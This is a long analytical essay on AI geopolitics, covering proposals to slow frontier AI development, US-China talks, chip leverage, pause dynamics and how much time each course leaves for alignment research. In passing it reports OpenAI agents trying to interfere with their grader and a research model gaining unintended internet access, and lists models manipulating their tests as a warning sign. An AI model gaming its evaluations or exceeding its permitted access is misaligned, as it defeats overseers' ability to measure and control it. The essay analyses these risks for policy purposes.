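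He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because both superpowers could tolerate caps when they already had more than enough missiles, while a speed limit that applied equally to both countries would keep the leader in front. Amodei told his American readers that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", which makes the proposal easier to sell in Washington but gives Beijing a reason to object.

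His better argument was that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. If research moves at ten times the ordinary pace, an eight-month lead equals more than six years of ordinary progress, but at twice the ordinary pace it equals only sixteen months. The country behind would have less to fear from a rival that kept to the limit. But a country that broke the limit would still get the tenfold pace, so the temptation to cheat would be as strong as before.

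*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) also reports Amodei's view that the democracies can slow down by themselves only by as much time as they are ahead, or Chinese projects could overtake them. A lead of four to eight months is too short for the extra year or two he hoped for, which would require a longer lead or an agreement with China.

Bauschard objects that Amodei never explains how a lead in models would turn into military domination. The country with the best model might not have the most factories, drones or electricity. Bauschard also thinks Amodei is inconsistent to warn that AI could escape human control while assuming that China's AI would serve the Chinese state. Amodei does say that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Still, if China's systems were likely to escape its control, Beijing would have its own reason to slow down,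 which would make an agreement easier to reach.

### Who agreed, and what they have done

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei the same day and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Musk wrote "Dario is right", and notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centers. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a hostile blog post, that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed. All of them endorsed slowing down in principle, but it is harder to agree on how much each company should slow.

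President Trump rejected the idea within days. He told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen, and said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that he sees AI mainly as a contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible. His refusal mattered because Amodei's plan needed the government's help for everything except the evaluators. The White House has since recommended steps similar to embedded evaluation in an accord with the industry, but these fall far short of limiting the pace of AI development.

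OpenAI had already begun to pause some of its work. In August it said it would slow development of a new model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. Later that month, on 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, as OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

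These pauses count against the claim that no company will ever stop on its own. OpenAI halted its most valuable work without waiting for a law or for its rivals. But the September pause lasted eleven days, a small part of a lead measured in months, and OpenAI could resume once it had repaired a specific fault by cutting the models off from the internet. A company that paused until it had solved alignment would have no such repair to finish, and its competitors would move ahead in the meantime.

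Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. In November it promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, adds that the company is delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that keeping up the 14-day wait throughout an intelligence explosion would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

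Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day waits absurdly small. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, he revised the slower speed to 85. Over six generations of models, the waits would add up to twelve weeks. The comparison is fair if 14 days is all that Anthropic ever offers. Amodei called the waits a first small step, and Lifland, who wants much longer ones, thinks it useful for a company to practice.

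### Bringing China in before anyone has won

Aschenbrenner expected China to sign an agreement once it had lost the AI race, because it would have no better choice. In the autumn of 2026, several people proposed bringing China into an agreement while it could still win. Under such an agreement, China would not have to trust the promises of a country that had already beaten it, and it would have less reason to attack American data centers during the race. But both countries could still gain from cheating, so each proposal needs to make restraint worth more than a breakout.

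#### Threatening the supply of chips

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that Beijing will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. The United States should therefore be ready to throttle China's AI development by restricting its supply of chips, and should use that threat to get a deal that slows both countries. Amodei also wants to restrict chips, but mainly to keep the American lead, while Goldstein and Salib would trade the restrictions for an agreement.

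The threat works only if China wants the chips. Chinese developers have good reason to want Nvidia's, because Huawei cannot make nearly enough, though Chinese officials may well prefer that their companies buy from Huawei. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) claimed that China does not want the chips. A larger problem is that Washington may not want to carry out the threat. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, describes how the Trump administration has sold access to American chips for a share of the revenue, and a government that earns money from a trade will hesitate to end it. China can also retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025.

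In the compliance condition, supplying China with chips could raise the value of both restraint and a breakout. Suppose, as before, that China values a breakout at 100 and mutual restraint at 20, and would lose 20 if caught, so that inspectors must catch 67% of cheaters. If a steady supply of chips raised the value of restraint to 30, the figure would fall to 58%. But if China could also use those chips to break out, and this raised the value of a breakout to 120, inspectors would have to catch 64%, and the offer would achieve very little. Washington would therefore have to offer chips that it could switch off or that inspectors could watch, and Chinese leaders would be wary of depending on those.

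#### Agreeing on when to brake

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to chair Israel's authority against money laundering, would not try to negotiate a permanent speed limit. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs. These could include:

- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself
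- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- a sharp rise in dangerous biological or cyber skills
- an unusual surge in the use of compute
- methods of development that make it much harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

If dangerous capabilities appeared to be approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause particular kinds of work before those capabilities arrived. Wagman thinks Washington and Beijing could agree on this without agreeing about censorship, surveillance or military AI, because neither would benefit from losing control. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that each side does better by complying, which is the compliance condition.

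Apart from a surge in compute, most of her warning signs are hard to see from outside a company, as are the red lines in MAIM. But mistakes would probably do less harm under her pact. A government that misread a sign under MAIM might sabotage another country's data center, while under the pact it would ask both sides to slow down for a while. The country that was behind would have some reason to raise false alarms, because a pause could keep its rival from pulling further ahead. Requiring a panel from both countries to confirm each alarm would help, but it would also let either country delay a pause.

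A pact of this kind might also require a slowdown as soon as it took effect. Amodei says that AI has been speeding up its own development since the summer, and OpenAI's agents have tried to interfere with their grader. Two governments that signed Wagman's list today would have to decide immediately whether these events counted, and a country that expected them to count might prefer not to sign.

#### A modest start, or a pause as a signal

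The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published two days before Amodei's essay, is more modest. It suggests that the two governments use their official talks to define urgent safety concerns, share research and look for other areas of agreement. These steps would not immediately slow AI development, but they would require little of either side, and Wagman's pact could not work until the governments had agreed on what they were worried about.

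Lifland wants the United States to start with a much bolder move, pausing AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. A pause is more convincing than a speech because it requires a sacrifice, but it would also use up part of the American lead before China had promised anything. If the lead were four to eight months, a two-month pause would use up between a quarter and a half of it.

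#### How China has responded

The Chinese government's first response to Amodei's essay was hostile, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The response came from the commerce ministry, and its hostility is unsurprising because the essay asked Washington to cut off Chinese companies' chips. The ministry is responsible for trade, so its reaction is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a slowdown that applied equally to both countries. But it does suggest that Amodei cannot easily combine an offer to cooperate with a demand for tighter export controls.

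Chinese scientists have been more receptive to limits. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That limit is close to the one Amodei now wants. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, signed the statement, as did Bengio. The scientists did not speak for their government, though, and their statement left open how anyone would enforce the red lines.

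### Commercial pressure and antitrust law

Many critics doubt that companies competing for customers and investors will hold themselves back. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's newsletter of the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), added that Amodei's worries had not led him to delay the sale. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replied that banks listen to them because the government can punish banks. An evaluator invited by a company has much less power.

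Others suspect that the company leaders want to hold back their competitors more than themselves. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quotes, said that Amodei's essay made a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

Amodei's November essay addresses part of this criticism by outlining a law that would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block Anthropic's own models. OpenAI also told the Associated Press that it was holding off on going public this year while it worked on safety. But Anthropic's voluntary measures do not yet show how much money it would give up. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait, so investors do not seem to have expected the wait to cost much.

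A company that slows down alone also risks letting a less careful competitor take the lead. Before the September essay, Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). This is a good reason for companies to act together, but American antitrust law makes that difficult. Competitors may not agree to restrict their output, and a promise by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to delay their next models could look like such an agreement. In 1969 the government sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

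Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need the government's support. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, because any company may admit evaluators or postpone its own model, but antitrust law becomes a problem when it promises to postpone a model if its rivals do the same, which is the kind of promise that would relieve the commercial pressure.

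Antitrust law is a serious barrier only as long as the government doesn't want a slowdown, because the government could remove it fairly easily. Congress could write the limits into law, so that companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement with each other. The Defense Production Act also allows officials to protect some voluntary agreements from antitrust suits, as they did for medical suppliers during the pandemic in 2020.

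### How far a lead would stretch

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the most common objection in Washington, which is that Chinese companies would use an American slowdown to catch up. How quickly they caught up would depend on whether they slowed down too. Let u be the pace of American companies during the slowdown and c the pace of Chinese ones, both as a share of the usual American pace. The lead then shrinks by (c − u) months for every month that passes, and the delay the Americans gain before China draws level is

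delay = lead × (1 − u) / (c − u)

The table supposes that American companies cut their pace to half.

| Chinese pace (c) | Delay gained from a 4-month lead | Delay gained from an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 months | 8 months |
| 90% | 5 months | 10 months |
| 75% | 8 months | 16 months |
| 60% | 20 months | 40 months |

The top row matches Amodei's rule that democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead. The other rows show why he might hope for more. Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to copy during a slowdown, and tighter export controls would leave them short of chips. If that cut their pace by a quarter, American companies could gain more than a year from an eight-month lead, though their lead would be gone by the end.

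If China slowed to the same pace as the United States, the American lead would stop shrinking and the slowdown could last as long as both sides wanted. An agreement is therefore worth much more than a few extra months of lead. But measures that would slow China without an agreement, such as cutting off its chips, are also likely to make Beijing less willing to sign one. Goldstein and Salib propose offering to relax the pressure in return for a deal, an offer Amodei has not made.

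### The jump when a pause ends

A pause can also lose much of its value when it ends. If companies stop training large models but keep buying chips and improving their algorithms, the first model they train afterward can be far more powerful than the last one before the pause. At 2024 growth rates, with compute and algorithmic efficiency each tripling every year, the first training run after a two-year pause could use 81 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Without a pause, companies would train several models in between, and researchers could find new dangers in the weaker ones first.

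Lifland's model suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers will keep working during the six weeks, so the training run will use better methods when it starts. The 14-day wait does more, because it slows the research itself. This is one simulation, but it suggests that a rule that delays training without slowing research will gain very little.

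The jump would probably be smaller than 81-fold. To find many of the best new methods, researchers need large experiments, which a pause could forbid. Companies would also have less reason to buy chips if they could not use them to train new models, although they would still want some to serve their customers.

Governments could reduce the jump further by limiting how much research and how many chips accumulate. MIRI's draft treaty restricts research and lets its council cap chip production, but this requires much more intrusive rules. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research, which would slow the discovery of new methods while still letting companies serve customers. But companies could switch chips from serving customers to research within hours, so the day the cap ended would still be dangerous.

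The pause could also end in stages. If each new training run could use at most three times as much effective compute as the last, companies would need four steps to use up an 81-fold increase. With a 90-day wait after each step, this would take about a year, plus training time. Each country would have to trust that the other was taking the steps one at a time, even though both already owned enough chips to take all four at once.

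## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. They had also agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons and, according to the American government, that humans should be involved in other major military decisions. They had not agreed to slow or limit the development of AI.

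Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful", meaning one that would restrain the race to superintelligence. The two governments have announced nothing that would do that, so he has been right for two and a half years. But he never predicted that they would refuse to talk, and arms control between the superpowers also included very modest agreements.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

According to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai, the official talks began with a meeting in San Francisco in November 2023, where President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, and Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House led the American one.

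In statements afterward, the White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the Chinese statement, described the result as "very limited consensus" with no agreement. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

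After Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House said they had affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and Beijing did not dispute this account. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called this a big victory for Biden, because China had reportedly spent months resisting any talks on nuclear arms.

The promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions required very little of either country. The United States already had this policy, and neither country is known to have wanted a machine that could launch missiles by itself. The promise also does not cover AI in early-warning systems, which could mislead a president who has only minutes to decide. Its main value is that China accepted a rule about nuclear weapons and AI at all.

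### Beijing, May 2026

AI came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, but not AI. Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". When they asked what kind, he said "standard guardrails", as reported in The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026).

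The Chinese account came a few days later and was more definite. On 19 May a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). This confirmed what Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had already said. Bessent had also told CNBC that the two countries would establish a safety protocol covering who gets to use AI, according to NOTUS, an American news site. The agreements announced since then don't include such a protocol.

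Both governments also said they wanted a relationship of "strategic stability", but they meant different things by it. Liu explains in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* that Americans usually use the phrase to mean reducing the risk of conflict between rivals. Beijing also takes it to mean that the United States must respect China's "core interests", above all on Taiwan, and stop defining the relationship mainly as a competition. An American negotiator who sought an AI agreement in the name of strategic stability might therefore find that Beijing expected concessions on Taiwan in return.

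The summit's main product was two boards to manage trade and investment. Liu notes that the trade board deals with "non-sensitive goods", which leaves out AI and advanced chips, so AI would need its own forum. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* counted building such institutions among the summit's most profound achievements. The Next Web considered Trump's remarks on AI more a "procedural signal" than a policy. That description fits better for AI, on which the summit produced only a plan to talk.

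### The September dialogue and incident channel

The plan became more concrete in September. Bessent worked on an incident channel with Chinese officials during talks officially about trade, the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that at the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs.

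The two governments then published accounts that match almost word for word. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
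| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The close match suggests diplomats negotiated the text together, which makes this the best documented of the agreements. The obvious difference is the name, though an "SI incident", as Trump uses the term, could involve an ordinary model.

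The White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese government wrote "AI" throughout its text the next day, and Xinhua, the state news agency, still used "AI" for Xi's remarks in November. If the White House reported an agreement that Beijing then ignored, its other reports of what Xi has accepted need confirmation from a Chinese text, even though the name itself hardly matters.

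The channel reminded some people of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The Chinese statement about it was a single page and "light on details", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

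### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting in a speech on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

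Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. Xinhua reported the meeting in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, edited by Xiong (2026) for the Chinese news site Guangming Online. The report has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against its security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump wanted to cooperate more on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

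The American version came mostly from interviews. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention such an agreement. Xi's sentence about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but much vaguer, and does not mention the armed forces.

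Bessent's wording is also weaker than the Lima statement, in which the leaders said that humans must control the decision. His version requires only that a human be "involved" in a decision that AI makes. An officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in a few minutes is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

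Aschenbrenner feared that a country with superintelligence could disarm its rivals, and even a well-drafted rule of this kind would not prevent that. The country could use superintelligence to design the weapons, plan the attack and carry it out without breaking the rule, as long as a person gave the order.

There is even less evidence of an agreement on "minimum guardrails". Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails on AI, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Xinhua's account doesn't mention guardrails. Without a definition or Chinese confirmation, this is better described as a shared sentiment than an agreement.

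It is also unclear what happened to the dialogue. Both governments had promised a session in November, but neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions one.

### What China says it wants

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023, already said that AI should always remain under human control, so Xi's sentence about human control was not a concession to Trump. In August, Sun Xiaobo quoted Xi on human control at a United Nations meeting in Xi'an (Sun, 2026, *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*).

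The rest of the Initiative is less welcome in Washington. It opposes forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI and using "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply chain, which plainly includes American chip controls. It also favors a leading role for the United Nations, where developing countries are likely to give China more support than it would find in a club of rich democracies.

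Chinese officials have kept to this position. Xi called for a "just and equitable system" of governance in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Before the conference, the ministry had presented it as a platform for international cooperation under the Initiative (*Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends Press*, 2026).

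This position is partly self-serving, since China is behind in chips and would gain from a rule against withholding them. Xi also risks little by calling for safeguards when Trump can be relied on to refuse them. But if the position is sincere, Beijing would want access to technology in return for accepting limits, and would probably reject Amodei's combination of pacing and tighter chip controls.

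### What the agreements leave out

The incident channel has no published threshold for an alert. On 20 September, five days before Xi's visit ended, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because one had gained limited access to the internet. The public texts do not show whether Washington would have to report such an event to Beijing, or whether a model would first have to attack a Chinese computer. A low threshold would force companies to reveal embarrassing faults to a rival, but with a higher one the warning might come too late to be useful.

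American and Soviet negotiators were more precise. In a 1971 agreement, each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could lead to nuclear war. An annex to the 1963 agreement on the original hotline specified the cables, radio backup and teleprinters. Washington and Beijing have published no comparable details about who will staff the AI channel, whether they will be on duty at night, or how quickly they must reply.

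These details matter because Chinese officials have not always answered American calls in a crisis. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. In February 2023 the Chinese defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, although a direct line had linked the two defense ministries since 2008. In both cases Beijing may have wanted time to decide what to say, which an incident involving a fast-spreading AI agent might not allow.

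The channel would help most with accidents, when both sides have reason to tell the truth. In the earlier example of spies watching for secret research, about 69% of their alarms were false. If calls cleared up half of those false alarms, the share of alarms that were false would fall to about 53%. But a government that was cheating would lie on the call. If its denials also succeeded half the time, the share would return to 69%, and half of the violations the spies had noticed would go unpunished.

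The agreements also include no verification. Inspectors could not easily check the military understanding even if both governments invited them, because a software update could take the human out of a weapon's control system overnight. The dialogue and the channel don't need inspectors, since neither restricts what anyone may build. A government could race to superintelligence without breaking any of these agreements.

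### Confidence-building or cheap talk

The hopeful reading is that limited agreements between rivals can lead to broader ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. They signed the accidents agreement in September 1971 and their first limits on missiles the following May. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, made a similar case for the September summit. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

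Unofficial talks could provide some of the substance the official ones lack. In November 2025, more than 30 American and Chinese participants met in Dubai for the thirteenth round of talks on AI and security. They discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and tried to agree on what "loss of control" means, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). To set a threshold for the incident channel, officials could start with that work or with the joint paper on verification that researchers from both countries published five days after the Shenzhen meeting.

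The nuclear precedent is weaker than the dates suggest, though. The superpowers had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958 and over missiles since 1969, and the accidents agreement came out of the missile talks. In both cases, they reached the easy agreements while already negotiating limits, and there is no sign of such negotiations between Washington and Beijing.

A closer precedent is the cyber agreement that Xi made with President Obama in September 2015. They promised that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking, and set up a regular dialogue and a hotline. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. China had promised more in it than it has in anything it has accepted on AI, and the dialogue and hotline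 were not enough to preserve that promise.

The less hopeful reading follows from the 2024 argument. If both governments think a few months' lead could be decisive, they will sign only agreements that won't set them back in the race. Everything agreed so far fits this description. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the military understanding, and in the same interview he called for American companies to keep their lead. He also said China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 chips. If so, Washington has less to offer in exchange for restraint than Goldstein and Salib assume.

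But we can't yet tell which of the two readings is right, because the first steps in a serious negotiation would probably also require little of either country. Washington and Beijing have announced the kind of hotline that MIRI recommended as an early step toward a treaty. A promise to report large training runs, which MIRI also recommended, would be better evidence that they were serious, because each country would be revealing something about its progress to a rival. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods is a little closer to this than the other agreements are, but countries can share methods without revealing results.

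Diplomacy has moved slowly. It took three years to get from the San Francisco meeting to a dialogue, and nobody has publicly described the dialogue's second session. Before the September summit, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, gave sensible advice in the title of *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), which continues, "Don't count them out either."

### Miami and the Manchester Compact

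As of 5 December, Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. After Shenzhen, Reuters listed tariff issues, not AI, as the unfinished business for the summit.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office said this would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Disclosure and independent checks are among the things missing from the agreements between Washington and Beijing. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could weaken the compact or block it.

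## How much time each course leaves for alignment

One of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a long American lead was to give researchers time to make superintelligence safe. Supporters of a treaty, a slowdown or a standoff say their own plans would do the same, but they don't all mean the same thing by "time". Calendar time is how long before anyone builds superintelligence. Lead time is how long the leading country could stop before its rival caught up. Research time is how much alignment work people and AI systems finish, measured in months of work at the pace people managed before AI could help.

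If two countries are tied and both are ten years from superintelligence, they have plenty of calendar time but neither has a lead. If a company's AI systems did alignment research ten times as fast as people do, the company could in principle fit five years of research into a six-month pause. But treaties and laws need calendar time, because AI can't do much to speed up a Senate vote or an inspection in Guizhou.

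### What each course could buy

In the table, "own" marks a figure from the people who proposed the course, and "outside" marks someone else's estimate. "Inferred" marks a figure that follows from the measured American lead or from what the two governments have signed.

| Course | Time it could buy | Who controls the time | What could cut it short | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
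| Decisive lead | Six months' delay out of a two-year lead (own); four to eight months at most with the present lead (inferred) | Washington and the leading American companies | Theft of model weights; Chinese sabotage; overestimating the lead | A longer lead; much better security at the labs |
| MAIM | "Some years" (own) | Whichever rival is watching | Secretly automated research; hardened data centers; war | Red lines that both sides can see; better intelligence |
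| Treaty halt | "Potentially decades" (own) | Washington and Beijing, either of which could leave | Withdrawal; hidden chips; better algorithms | A register of chips; inspectors; monitoring of researchers |
| Coordinated slowdown | "An extra year or two" (own); two to five months from a 60-to-90-day wait between models (outside) | The companies, or governments once they legislate | A company or country that won't join; a jump when it ends | A law; evaluators inside companies; verification, if China joins |
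| Present talks | None (inferred) | Trump and Xi | Nothing, since they delay nothing | An agreement to negotiate limits |

Nobody should add the rows together, because an American slowdown that China doesn't join comes out of the American lead.

The courses that promise the most time for alignment also take the longest to prepare. If superintelligence were two years away and inspectors needed three years to get ready, the treaty would come too late to provide the decades it promises, unless both governments accepted the crude version in which companies switch off their data centers. MAIM needs less preparation, but an alignment team can't plan a research program around the "some years" it offers, because they end whenever a frightened rival decides to act or a developer crosses the red line undetected.

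### How political will turns into time

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, came at the problem from the other direction. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, asked how much time researchers would have at each level of political will:

- Plan A needs strong international cooperation. It allows about ten years of heavy spending on safety while AI improves slowly and under control.
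- Plan B needs only the US government, which secures one to three years of lead for safety work.
- Plan C needs only the leading AI company, which spends its own lead of two to nine months. It then hands the work over to AI systems quickly, and perhaps in a "janky" way.
- Plan D needs almost nobody. A small team inside a mostly indifferent company does what it can with a limited share of the compute.

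These figures are for planning and are not forecasts. A treaty with China would fall under Plan A, and Aschenbrenner's two-year lead under Plan B. The measured American lead of four to eight months would fit Plan C, but a company may have less time than that for alignment, since its closest competitor is probably another American company.

The delays companies have volunteered so far are near the bottom of this scale. Anthropic's 14-day waits would barely reach the range for Plan C even if added up over six generations of models, and OpenAI's longest pause was two weeks.

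Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that could last decades, would say ten years is too short. Others doubt that the full ten years would be available. In 2026 Greenblatt and the forecasters in Lifland's group expanded Plan A into a long scenario called *AI 2040*, as Mowshowitz describes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. In the online discussion of the scenario, one reader objected that limits on giant computing clusters might not be enough, because researchers who were free to talk to each other would probably find an algorithm that made AI superhuman on modest hardware.

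The arithmetic supports the objection. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after ten years a developer would need about 59,000 times less compute to get the same result. No plausible cap on chips could make up for that, so a ten-year plan would need limits on research like those in MIRI's draft treaty.

### How much AI has already sped up research

A month of lead now represents more AI progress than it did when Greenblatt wrote in 2025. Staff of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out eight weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown.

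Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's best estimate that Anthropic has been improving its models 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

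Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable, but it is a bad sign for any agreement that would require showing Beijing how fast American research was moving.

A doubling may not sound like much after Aschenbrenner's forecast of a tenfold speed-up, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the researchers themselves must have sped up far more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes roughly as follows. Progress comes from larger training runs and from better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve two or three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for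 experiments, and if the two matter equally,

speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labor)

so labor must have sped up by a factor of between 2² and 3², or four to nine. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which pushes her estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve. If the effect compounded, Cotra says, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year.

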